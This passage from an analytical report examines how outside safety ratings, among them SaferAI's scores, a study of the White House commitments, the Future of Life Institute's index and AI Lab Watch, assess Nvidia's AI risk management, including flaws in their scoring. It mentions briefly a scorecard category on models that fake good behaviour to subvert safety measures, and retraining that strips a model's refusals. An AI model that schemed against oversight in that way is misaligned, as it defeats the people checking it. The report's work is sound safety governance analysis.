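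- **Telling the authorities.** In the group on risk treatment, SaferAI finds no commitment by Nvidia to notify governments of severe risks. In the group on governance, it credits Nvidia with mechanisms for sharing information with authorities.
- **Listing risks.** SaferAI credits Nvidia under risk identification with covering four kinds of hazard, but under governance gives it 10% for reporting its risks, on the ground that the framework does not make clear what they are. G42, Meta, Amazon and Magic each got 50% for listing their risks and promising documents such as model cards. Nvidia does both.
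- **Frequency of tests.** The explanation grants Nvidia partial credit, but the mark is 0%.

In two of these contradictions, the researcher who marked governance contradicts the one who marked everything else, which may be why the reviewers missed them.

The results also contain an arithmetical error. On the indicators that would show rising risk, Nvidia's three marks are 10%, 0% and 10%, weighted 45%, 45% and 10%. Their weighted average is 5.5%, but the results give 15%. Several other companies' scores on the same line are also wrong. Correcting Nvidia's would lower its risk analysis score to 10% and its overall score from 15.8% to 15.3%, which rounds to 15%.

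SaferAI has revised the paper since 2025, and the current version refers to events of February 2026. Parts of the discussion seem to come from an older draft, since G42's governance score is 42% in the discussion but 38% in the results, and OpenAI's is 39% in the discussion but 35% in the results. Nvidia's overall score and its four group scores are the same throughout the paper.

Nvidia's score is about half of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and no plausible correction for these problems would close that gap. But Nvidia, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft all score between 16% and 18%, which is too close to rank them.

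### Leaving out the model cards

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used everything that companies had published, but its current ratings use only their safety frameworks. The change affects Nvidia more than most companies because Nvidia publishes a lot about its individual models and its framework refers readers to the model cards for the results of its risk assessments.

Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. A framework commits a company to continuing practice, whereas a model card may describe something it did once. Their example is Anthropic, which wrote about open-ended searches for unknown risks in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't mention them, outsiders can't tell whether they continue. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting everything could favour the largest. Finally, a company's model cards can be more detailed for some models than for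 others, which makes them hard to mark consistently.

These reasons make sense for a study of commitments. Nvidia's existing cards could not show what it would do with a frontier model anyway, since Nvidia states in its framework that it is not developing one. But they could show whether Nvidia follows its ordinary procedure, and excluding them has an odd effect on the score. SaferAI gives Nvidia 50% for sharing the results of its assessments, largely because Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia stores all relevant data from the process in its model cards, yet SaferAI does not check any of the cards. Nvidia is more open than its 16% suggests if the cards do contain the hazard scores and the remaining risks, but if they don't, SaferAI has given it credit for a commitment it is not keeping.

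Rating companies only on their frameworks can reverse their order. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues regard the two kinds of rating as complementary. A reader who sees only one could easily mistake it for an overall rating of how safe a company is.

### SaferAI's links with the companies

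Nvidia's staff knew of SaferAI's approach before SaferAI scored them. The first footnote in the framework by Simkin and colleagues cites a 2024 paper on rating AI developers' risk management, whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the current scores. The citation does not mean that Nvidia wrote its framework to please SaferAI, and the framework lacks the auditor and thresholds that Nvidia would presumably have included for that purpose.

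SaferAI has a closer link with G42, whose framework it helped to write. It then placed that framework third of the twelve, with 24%, and second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and the framework contains commitments that support the high marks, such as annual external audits. But G42 had help from people who knew what the criteria would reward, and Nvidia may not have had any, so comparing the two companies partly measures who got advice. G42 alone has the top mark on three criteria, but removing it would lower the peer ceiling by only about 1.5 points.

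### Scoring promises instead of practice

A few sentences can change a score considerably. G42 got 90% on external audit for promising annual audits and outside expert advice. If Nvidia adopted the same wording and got the same mark, its overall score would rise by 2.25 points, to the median of 18%. Naver got 90% for a board committee because of one line that gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. If Nvidia also added that line and got the same mark, its score would reach 20%, the same as Google DeepMind's. Nvidia could publish both passages before hiring an auditor or changing how it tests its models.

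SaferAI has serious reasons for scoring the text of frameworks. Companies write frameworks so that others can judge their plans before a dangerous model exists, and at that stage there is little practice to examine. A public promise also gives employees, investors and regulators something to hold the company to. Laws have started to rely on these documents too. Companies can use them to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues argue that their criteria cover what a company ought to document publicly, and that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

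The argument is strongest where Nvidia has written nothing. If the company has an external auditor for its AI risk process, it would lose little by saying so. The argument is weaker for precise thresholds and conditions for pausing, because a company that may have to pay for breaking its promises has a reason to keep them vague. Stelling and colleagues reply that this liability is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. They are right, but it also means that a vague framework could reflect either carelessness or legal caution.

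High marks are also hard to interpret, because companies don't always do what their frameworks promise. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that many measures in the frameworks are voluntary, and cited research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The highest mark on 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria went to a company outside the five that it considers the leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from the others, or that companies without frontier models find ambitious promises easier because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation could apply to Nvidia, since its promise to restrict access to the weights of a frontier model requires nothing of the company while it has no such model.

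How to interpret the 16% score also depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish frameworks that help a company develop its own methods, where flexible language is useful, from frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account, where such language is a defect. Nvidia's five categories may well help an engineer decide how much scrutiny a new product needs, and SaferAI gives little credit for that. The low score is about right for someone outside the company who wants to predict whether Nvidia would withhold a dangerous model, because the framework specifies no limit, no trigger for a pause and no independent person who would report a breach.

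An outside audit would settle much of this disagreement. It could establish whether the risk teams can delay a launch, whether the drills take place and whether engineers fill in the model cards as the procedure requires. Nvidia is the only one of the twelve companies to score 0% on SaferAI's external audit criterion. That criterion makes up only 2.5% of the total score, but it would do the most to show whether Nvidia's other marks are accurate.

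## Nvidia's record on its White House commitments

Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence that the sixteen signatories of the White House commitments had done what they promised, whereas SaferAI scored Nvidia's written policy. For Nvidia, they found enough evidence on 15 of 30 indicators, or 50%. Nvidia's score is the same in both versions of the paper, but the mean is 53.3% in the conference version and 52.3% in a longer one. Nvidia ties with Salesforce for eighth place, behind IBM and the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

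The eight companies that signed in September 2023, including Nvidia, averaged 44.6%, compared with 69.0% for the seven that signed in July. Both groups had at least 15 months before the search closed, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suit the July group's businesses better. That is plausible, since the September group signed much the same text.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but about half of the marks are 1s, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is roughly (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51 if both scorers gave 1s as often as they appear in the final results. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it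 is perfect, and statisticians usually call 0.51 moderate. On average the two scorers disagreed on about seven of a company's 30 indicators. Nvidia is only one indicator below the mean, so we can infer very little from that gap.

### What Nvidia met and missed

For indicators about a particular model, the researchers scored each company on its flagship as of the end of 2024. Nvidia's was Nemotron-4 340B, a language model from that year. It is separate from the Nemotron 4 family that Nvidia plans to launch in 2027.

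| Commitment | Score | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | Internal testing; external testing | Testing for every risk on the White House's list |
| Sharing information | 1 of 4 | Membership of a forum on safety standards | Sharing with companies; sharing with government; a forum that exchanges sensitive information on risks |
| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | None | Secure storage; detection of insider threats; limits on staff access |
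| Rewards for reporting flaws | 0 of 2 | None | A bounty or prize for AI flaws; AI in an existing bounty programme |
| Marking AI-made content | 4 of 4, by default | Marks on audio; marks on images; detection tools; work on a technical standard | None |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; societal risks; adversarial tests | Evaluations of severe risks |
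| Research on social harms | 1 of 4 | AI safety research | Empowered trust and safety team; privacy; protection of children |
| Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | Research on health and climate | AI training for students and workers; public understanding of AI |

Nvidia did best on public reporting, where it met six of seven indicators. OpenAI met five, and only Anthropic met all seven. Nvidia's technical report gave benchmark results, tests for societal risks and red-teaming results. Its model cards listed intended uses and the risks of toxic language, unsafe content and bias, and its licence listed prohibited uses. These six points make up 40% of Nvidia's total. If each commitment counted equally, regardless of its number of indicators, Nvidia's score would fall to 42% and the mean to 48%.

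Nvidia lost two points for the same omission. It lost the seventh reporting point because its technical report contained no safety evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a red-teaming point because it had not shown that its testers covered areas such as CBRN and hacking. The reporting commitment covers evaluations that a company has conducted, so if Nvidia ran no CBRN tests, it fell short on red-teaming but had no results to report.

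On red-teaming, Wang and colleagues also held Nvidia to a slightly stricter promise than the one it signed. The White House asked the second group to give significant attention to each listed risk "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The July text that the researchers quote in their criteria, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), does not include those words. Nvidia could argue that a language model from 2024 could not copy itself, but it would struggle to argue that biology and hacking risks were irrelevant, because a general-purpose model answers questions on both and its developer needs tests to find out how dangerous the answers are. Nvidia's score of 0 is probably right, and only OpenAI and Anthropic scored 1.

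Nvidia's point for external red-teaming looks too generous. Nvidia got it for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge in 2023, before its flagship model, Nemotron-4 340B, existed. The White House commitment is to a testing regime that draws on independent experts for all major releases. Microsoft got 0 because it had not made clear whether outside experts had tested its models, and the contest doesn't show that any had tested Nvidia's flagship either.

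The researchers scored Nvidia less generously on education. They gave OpenAI a point for helping to provide free AI courses for schoolteachers, but gave Nvidia none for certifying educators, reasoning that Nvidia's programme did not target workers or the wider public. OpenAI's courses, as the researchers describe them, did not target those groups either. If Nvidia had got this point and lost the one for external red-teaming, its total would have stayed the same.

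Nvidia earned its only point for information sharing by joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which all sixteen companies had joined. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum was worth two more points, because the researchers took it as evidence that a company shared information with other companies, including about sensitive risks. Nvidia was not a member, but joining would have raised its score to 57%, regardless of what it then shared. Nvidia had also contributed to NAIRR, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing resources, and worked with the defence research agency DARPA on identifying AI-generated images. Neither earned a point, because the researchers found no sign that Nvidia had given the government non-public information about risks.

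Nvidia's point for safety research came from NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that developers use to keep chatbots within set limits. Nvidia released the toolkit in April 2023, five months before it signed the commitments, according to Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, a company blog post from the day of the signing. The researchers counted anything since the start of 2023, so a company could score for work it had finished before making its commitments. They recognise this problem and want companies to report what they changed because of their commitments.

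Some of Nvidia's zero scores have little to do with its unusual business. The researchers found no evidence that Nvidia had an empowered trust and safety team or worked to protect children. Salesforce and Palantir, which are not known mainly as model developers, both got the point for protecting children because they worked with others against child sexual abuse material. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

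### Full marks for labels it did not need

The researchers judged that the commitment on marking AI-made content did not apply to Nvidia, because it concerns sound and images and Nemotron-4 340B produces text. They gave Nvidia all four points by default, which made up more than a quarter of its total. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks on this commitment, many for the same reason. The average among companies whose models produce sound or images was 83.9%.

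Looking only at the flagship was also a questionable shortcut. The researchers' criteria for watermarks refer to any of a company's publicly available models, and Finkle mentions Picasso, an image-generation service on which Nvidia was working with Getty Images. Picasso may still have fallen outside the promise's limited scope, but then the researchers should have left the four indicators out of the calculation. If Picasso was covered, they should have checked whether Nvidia marked its images.

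The commitment on model weights has the opposite effect, because Nvidia scored zero on all three of that commitment's indicators. The table shows the scores without one or both commitments. The means combine the averages published by Wang and colleagues and leave out the same indicators for every company.

| Indicators counted | Nvidia | Mean of sixteen companies |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 53% |
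| Without weight security | 15 of 27 (56%) | 57% |
| Without content marking | 11 of 26 (42%) | 47% |
| Without either | 11 of 23 (48%) | 51% |

Nvidia stays below the mean in every row, and removing both commitments barely changes its score. The three zeros and the four free points almost cancel out, so the 50% score alone does not reveal that seven of the 30 indicators suit Nvidia poorly. A critic who removed only the security indicators, because Nvidia publishes its weights anyway, would still be counting the free points.

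### Securing weights before publishing them

Nvidia sells security services to other companies, including software that can detect insider threats. The researchers gave Nvidia no points for these services because it had not clearly disclosed using them to protect its own models. They found no information on whether Nvidia limits which employees can access its models' weights.

Unlike Nvidia, Palantir gets all three security points by default in the detailed results because it is "not a frontier model developer to our knowledge", though Simkin and colleagues say much the same about Nvidia. With those three points, Nvidia would have 18 of 30, or 60%, and would overtake IBM.

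Not having a frontier model would be a poor reason to give Nvidia the points, because the version of the promise it signed applies to models that surpass the company's own best, whether or not they are at the frontier. A better reason for exempting Palantir is that the researchers scored it on AIP, a software platform, and it may have had no model weights of its own to protect. The paper is also inconsistent about Palantir. The main text lists it among eleven companies with 0% on weight security, but the average of 22.9% in the conference version is possible only if Palantir has 100%. With Palantir at 0%, the average is 16.7%, which matches the 17% in the abstract.

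The promise makes sense for a company that gives its models away, because it covers only "unreleased" weights. Signatories agreed to treat those weights as core intellectual property, restrict them to staff who need them, watch for insider threats and store them securely enough to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". For Nvidia, these duties last from training until publication, and indefinitely for any model it does not release.

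Security before release matters because Nvidia can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. Tests before release are much less useful if someone can steal the weights while Nvidia is still deciding whether to publish them. A thief might also get a version without the planned safety training, though this danger was small for Nemotron-4 340B because Nvidia published the base version as well as the one trained to follow instructions. Tampering may be a greater danger for an open-weight developer, since an insider who altered a model before release could reach everyone who downloaded it. The White House text doesn't mention this risk, but limits on staff access would help prevent it.

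Nvidia could fairly object that by the end of 2024 it had already published the weights of the model it was scored on, so it had no secret weights of that model to guard. The relevant evidence would have concerned its next models, and companies tend to say little about those. But a company can describe its general security without revealing what it is building. Microsoft got two of the three points, partly from an account of its practices written for the UK's 2023 AI summit, even though its flagship in the study was Phi-4, whose weights are also public. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail could weaken security, but they point out that at least one company met each indicator.

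It therefore seems right to keep the security indicators for Nvidia and drop the ones on content marking. That gives 11 of 26, or 42%.

### Different promises for different layers

Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should stop asking every AI company for the same promises. They recommend writing commitments either for one layer of the supply chain, with a clear list of the companies in it, or for individual companies, such as those that work in several layers. They cite as a model the commitments on image-based sexual abuse that the White House secured in 2024, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

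The White House took a small step toward tailoring the commitments to companies' roles in September 2023, when it added the sentence about their differing responsibilities. But it did not specify which promises applied to which roles, so each signatory could decide for itself which ones mattered. The researchers say little about this sentence and apply the same 30 indicators to every company, except where they give points by default.

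Nvidia would need its own commitments under this proposal because it works in several layers. Listing it only as a hardware company would exempt it from testing its Nemotron models, while a listing only as a model developer would leave out its chip business.

Sorting companies by layer would also not settle the argument about weights, because Nvidia and Anthropic both develop models but only Nvidia publishes the weights. A commitment for open-weight developers could focus on the period before release, for example by requiring outside experts to test a copy of the model retrained to stop refusing requests.

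Tailored commitments, though, would give companies more room to negotiate away promises they find inconvenient and make it harder for outsiders to compare the results. The uniform text at least let the researchers ask sixteen companies the same questions.

Their other two recommendations, that commitments should be precise and that the public should be able to verify them, would be easier to carry out. They name eight companies that had published accounts of their conduct under the commitments, and Nvidia is not one of them. They single out Anthropic's web page, which matches each commitment to what the company has done. Nvidia could use a similar page to state which promises it considers inapplicable and how it protects weights before release. This would not guarantee a better score, since Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty but the researchers gave it no points because it had not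 specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

### What has changed since 2024

Wang and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025 but did not extend their search beyond 2024. The commitments still seem to be in effect. The companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and according to the conference version, the later repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI did not undo them.

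Nvidia has since written more about security, and the measures in its August 2025 framework closely match the three indicators. They might not earn the points, because the researchers require a company to have put its measures into practice, and Nvidia promises to limit staff access only for a model that shows frontier capabilities. If all three counted, Nvidia's score would rise to 60% on the full set of indicators, or 54% without the content-marking indicators.

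Nvidia also runs a public bug bounty on the platform Intigriti, paying between $150 and $15,000 for a flaw, depending on its severity and the product. A third-party directory entry, *NVIDIA Public Bug Bounty*, lists eleven targets, including CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. None is a Nemotron model. The programme is useful because a flaw in CUDA could affect many AI systems, but it would get no credit under the researchers' criteria, which require a bounty to cover the company's flagship model or AI system.

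Nvidia could easily keep its promise by adding Nemotron to the bounty programme. The White House text lets companies either create a new bounty, contest or prize for AI flaws or add their AI systems to an existing bounty programme. The researchers scored these alternatives as two separate indicators, so a company that fully kept the promise by doing one could still get only half the points.

Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance on open-weight models in October 2026. The guidance would probably not improve Nvidia's score for information sharing, because the researchers count only non-public information.

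The automatic points for content marking would be harder to justify today. Soon after the search closed, Nvidia introduced Cosmos, a family of video-generating "world foundation models" for developing robots and self-driving vehicles. If the researchers repeated the study with a Nemotron language model as the flagship, Nvidia would again get four points without anyone checking how it marks video from Cosmos.

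## Safety ratings that leave Nvidia out

The study of the White House commitments covered Nvidia because Nvidia had signed them, and SaferAI scored Nvidia because the company had published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, and it has never graded Nvidia. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

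### How the index selects companies

The institute looks first for companies that have deployed the most capable models available, or that once did so and still invest in new frontier systems. It judged capability by the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

The French company Mistral, which the previous edition did not grade, probably got in because of the rule about continents. None of the other eight companies is European, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on the selection date, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai already represented Asia. The institute still kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research toward superintelligence.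 DeepSeek released its next model, V4, after the cut-off.

Neither exception applied to Nvidia. The index already had plenty of North American companies, and Nvidia had said in its safety framework that it was not developing frontier models. It could only have qualified on capability. On 11 April, its largest Nemotron 3 model was Super. Ultra, which is more than four times the size, did not come out until June.

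Nvidia presumably ranked too low, but readers of the report can't tell by how much. The institute links to an archived copy of the leaderboard but doesn't explain why it left out any particular company. It mentions the top ten only when explaining why it kept DeepSeek, and doesn't specify whether it means ten models or ten companies. If it means models, a few developers could fill all ten places. If Nemotron 4 Super does well on Arena in 2027, Nvidia could qualify without changing how it handles risk.

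Earlier editions also left Nvidia out. *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024) lists six companies in the first edition: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) includes DeepSeek as a seventh. The third edition added Alibaba Cloud, bringing the total to eight (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The main text of the 2026 report doesn't mention Nvidia. All three companies added after 2024 publish model weights, so Nvidia's openness can't explain its exclusion.

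Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both this index and SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI also scored Nvidia, but not Mistral. The institute gave Mistral, which had no safety framework, an F for safety frameworks but left out Nvidia, so its index doesn't show that Nvidia had one.

### Which indicators would suit Nvidia

The institute could probably grade Nvidia without redesigning the index. The table sorts the 37 indicators by how well the institute's definitions would fit a company that gives its models away and sells chips. Some of the placements are debatable.

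| Domain | Apply unchanged | Need adapting | Penalise open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Existential safety | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 7 | 3 |

All six indicators on risk assessment apply to Nvidia unchanged. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for drawing out those capabilities, experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm, outside review of the results, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. Nvidia can do all of these before it publishes a model. The reviewers criticized the leading companies here too, and found that none had run the experiments with human participants on the flagship model that the index assessed.

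Four benchmarks of safety traits such as honesty and resistance to misuse also apply unchanged, because a grader can run them as easily on a downloaded model as on a hosted one. The indicators on whistleblowing, safety research, and whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit apply unchanged too. Nvidia might have an advantage on support for outside safety research, because that indicator counts access to models and anyone can download Nemotron.

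Seven indicators would need some adapting:

- User privacy concerns how a company protects its users' data, but Nvidia never receives the conversations of people who run Nemotron on their own machines.
- System prompts are the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Whoever runs a downloaded model writes them, so Nvidia often has none to publish.
- Two indicators cover harmful incidents, one on the company's record and response and one on reporting to governments. Nvidia may never hear about an incident that involves a downloaded copy.
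- The indicator on military use covers companies that supply AI systems to armed forces. A grader would have to decide whether chips count, and whether Nvidia is responsible for a military user who simply downloads a model.
- The indicator on policy engagement covers companies' positions on AI safety laws, and a grader would have to decide whether export rules for chips belong there.
- The indicator on existential safety strategy is for companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A grader would first have to decide whether Nvidia is one of them.

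The other three indicators would penalise almost any company that publishes weights. One measures whether a company stops fine-tuning (further training) from disabling a model's safeguards. A company that hosts its model can inspect customers' training data or refuse to offer fine-tuning, but Nvidia can't do either once someone has a copy of the model. The second covers watermarking, which a company can't enforce if the user can switch off the software that adds the mark. The third, on how a company's framework treats risk, covers containment, safeguards on deployed models and continuous monitoring, which mostly depend on keeping control of the model.

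These three indicators would have a fairly small effect on the overall grade. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. Two of the three are among nine indicators on current harms, and the third is one of four on safety frameworks. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, the three would make up (2/9 + 1/4) / 6, or about 8%, of the total. The top grade is worth 4.3 points, so a company that got no credit for any of the three would lose at most 0.34 points, about the difference between a C+ and a C.

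That calculation is only a guide, because the institute lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator matters. A reviewer who thinks publishing weights is reckless could mark a company down much further. But the reviewers don't seem to have done this to Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which publish many of their models. Both got a C- for current harms, better than Meta's D- and xAI's F.

Unlike the White House study, the index has no separate indicator for the security of model weights. The institute considers this security critical but left out spending on it because companies rarely disclose how much they spend. The index would therefore avoid some of the trouble that Wang and colleagues had with Nvidia.

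Two other indicators are odd for reasons unrelated to open weights. They give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk. A company could reasonably disagree with the statement and still handle its models carefully. However, these are only two of the ten indicators on information sharing, and outside experts assign the grades.

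### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch (2025) is a scorecard by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. As of 13 July 2025, it scored seven companies: Anthropic (27%), Google DeepMind (21%), OpenAI (17%), Meta (5%), xAI (3%), Microsoft (3%) and DeepSeek (1%).

Two categories make up almost half of the total. Risk assessment (27%) covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Preventing scheming (21%) covers preparations for models that might fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures to gain power. The other categories are safety research, misuse, security against the most capable state hackers, information sharing and planning.

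Stein-Perlman doesn't give a rule for choosing companies on the site's front page. His focus on extreme risks would explain why he started with the developers of the most capable models, but it doesn't fully explain why Microsoft is included and Nvidia isn't. He may not have had time to add more. The Future of Life Institute says the scorecard was last updated on 15 September 2025, three months before the first Nemotron 3 model came out, so Nvidia's absence reflects its models before the current generation.

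AI Lab Watch has a separate page on companies' commitments, which it describes as unconnected to its scores, so signing the Seoul commitments would not have put Nvidia on the scorecard.

Some of the criteria would also have to change to cover Nvidia properly. The misuse category concerns models offered through an API, an online connection to a model on the company's own servers. Stein-Perlman thinks companies should prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse through an API. Those preparations would not prevent misuse of a downloaded copy of Nemotron, so Nvidia could earn points for protecting a service that attackers did not need to use.

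A score from AI Lab Watch might not have been very informative anyway. The lowest four companies are within four percentage points of each other, and Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights largely judgement calls. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a post announcing a rebuilt version of the site, he wrote that he mostly saw it as a collection of information. One reader asked him to drop the percentages because they were guesswork, but he maintained that they were much better than nothing. The site's descriptions are probably more useful than its numbers, and it has none for Nvidia.

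### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

Nvidia does appear on METR's list of published safety policies. METR links to Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment and eleven other companies' frameworks without grading them, and warns that listing a document does not mean it endorses the substance. It also names six signatories that have not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM has only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

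Nvidia therefore comes out ahead of six other signatories here, but readers would have to check its framework or SaferAI's ratings to learn that the company sets no clear threshold for withholding a model.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, uses its Seoul Commitment Tracker to grade the sixteen companies that signed the commitment in May 2024 (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of their promise by the 10 February 2025 deadline.

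Nvidia was probably not in that first set of grades. It joined the commitments only three days before the deadline, and The Midas Project's 19 February announcement mentions only the original sixteen. The organisation may have added Nvidia since.

It was reasonable to leave out Nvidia, which had signed only three days earlier. The original signatories had almost nine months to write a framework, and grading Nvidia on 10 February would mostly have measured whether it had one ready before it signed. But Nvidia also got no credit for publishing a policy fairly quickly. By March it was one of the twelve companies with a published policy in METR's comparison, while Mistral, one of the original sixteen signatories, still had none.

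Other organisations use these trackers as sources. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) refers to the Seoul Commitment Tracker in its account of the summits. ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, so government officials are likely to read the report. The companies a tracker chooses to cover early on can therefore affect what people learn from other publications years later.

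### Reasons for a short list

Grading a company takes a lot of work. The institute's evidence sheets for nine companies fill about 85 pages, and for each new company it has to research another 37 indicators and ask the reviewers to read the results. Stein-Perlman does everything himself. A rater that covered thirty companies would probably rely on shallower evidence, which would make its grades less useful.

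Raters also have good reason to start with the most capable models. The institute's report describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. If a rater can study only nine companies, it should choose a developer with a model like that over one whose models are much less capable.

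This argument is fairly strong for Nvidia's models as of April 2026, but it does not fully match the institute's own choices. The institute included DeepSeek, which was outside the top ten, and Mistral, which seems to have entered because of where it is based. Since it already makes exceptions for companies that matter for reasons other than rank, and plans to cover more companies, it could also include a developer whose models people download millions of times a month.

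Arena rankings also measure only part of the danger, because they are based on which answers people prefer, not on how much a model could help an attacker. A lower-ranked model that anyone can download and retrain may, for some purposes, be more dangerous than a higher-ranked one behind a company's filters. Laws use other criteria, such as training compute, which could lead to a different conclusion about Nvidia.

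### What Nvidia avoids by having no grade

The institute publishes recommendations for each company it grades. For example, it told Mistral to publish a full safety framework and Meta to set up audits of its framework. It publishes no recommendations for Nvidia. The institute also sends graded companies a survey of 35 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing, and publishes their answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied in 2026.

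Journalists also ask graded companies to respond. After the Winter 2025 edition, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a Google DeepMind spokesperson who promised to improve safety "at pace with capabilities", which is vague but on the record. Customers also lose information, because a business choosing an open-weight model can look up the index's grades for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral, but not for Nvidia.

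How much this matters depends on whether ratings change what companies do, and the evidence for that is weak. Seven companies have scores in both the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
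| Mean | 1.40 | 1.47 |

Six of the seven companies improved slightly, while xAI's score fell by almost half. Changes to the indicators and the panel could explain the small gains. New laws in California and the EU also gave companies reasons to publish more.

Disclosure offers somewhat better evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. A year later, Anthropic had also published its policy, and Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details of theirs. The index may have encouraged this, since it gives marks for such disclosure. But OpenAI published its policy only after journalists revealed terms that discouraged former staff from criticising the company, so press exposure can lead to disclosure without a grade. Companies can also stop cooperating with the index,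 as xAI did when it failed to return the 2026 survey.

Grades have not stopped companies from weakening their most important promises. The institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all in the index since 2024, had diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous limit. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar pattern of companies failing to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in a 2025 Future of Life Institute press release that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that only binding standards would solve the problem.

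METR credited Nvidia's framework with more elements in December 2025 than in March, even though the index had never graded the company. It is unclear whether any rating prompted the change. A grade from the institute would probably have pushed Nvidia to disclose more, particularly about whistleblowing and outside testing, but would have been much less likely to make it hold back a model.

The institute could fill part of the gap with little extra work. SaferAI already gives it evidence on companies' safety frameworks and has collected the same kind of evidence on Nvidia, so the reviewers could grade Nvidia in that domain alone. Even a list of the companies the institute considered and rejected, with their Arena ranks, would let readers distinguish a company that narrowly missed the cut-off from one the institute never considered.

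## Whether Nvidia's models count as frontier models

The Future of Life Institute presumably left Nvidia out of its index because Nvidia's models ranked too low, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models. Most definitions of a frontier model exclude the company's current models. But the largest current model comes fairly close to the training compute threshold at which EU law presumes a "systemic risk", and a model Nvidia released in 2024 is well above that threshold.

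### Relative and fixed definitions

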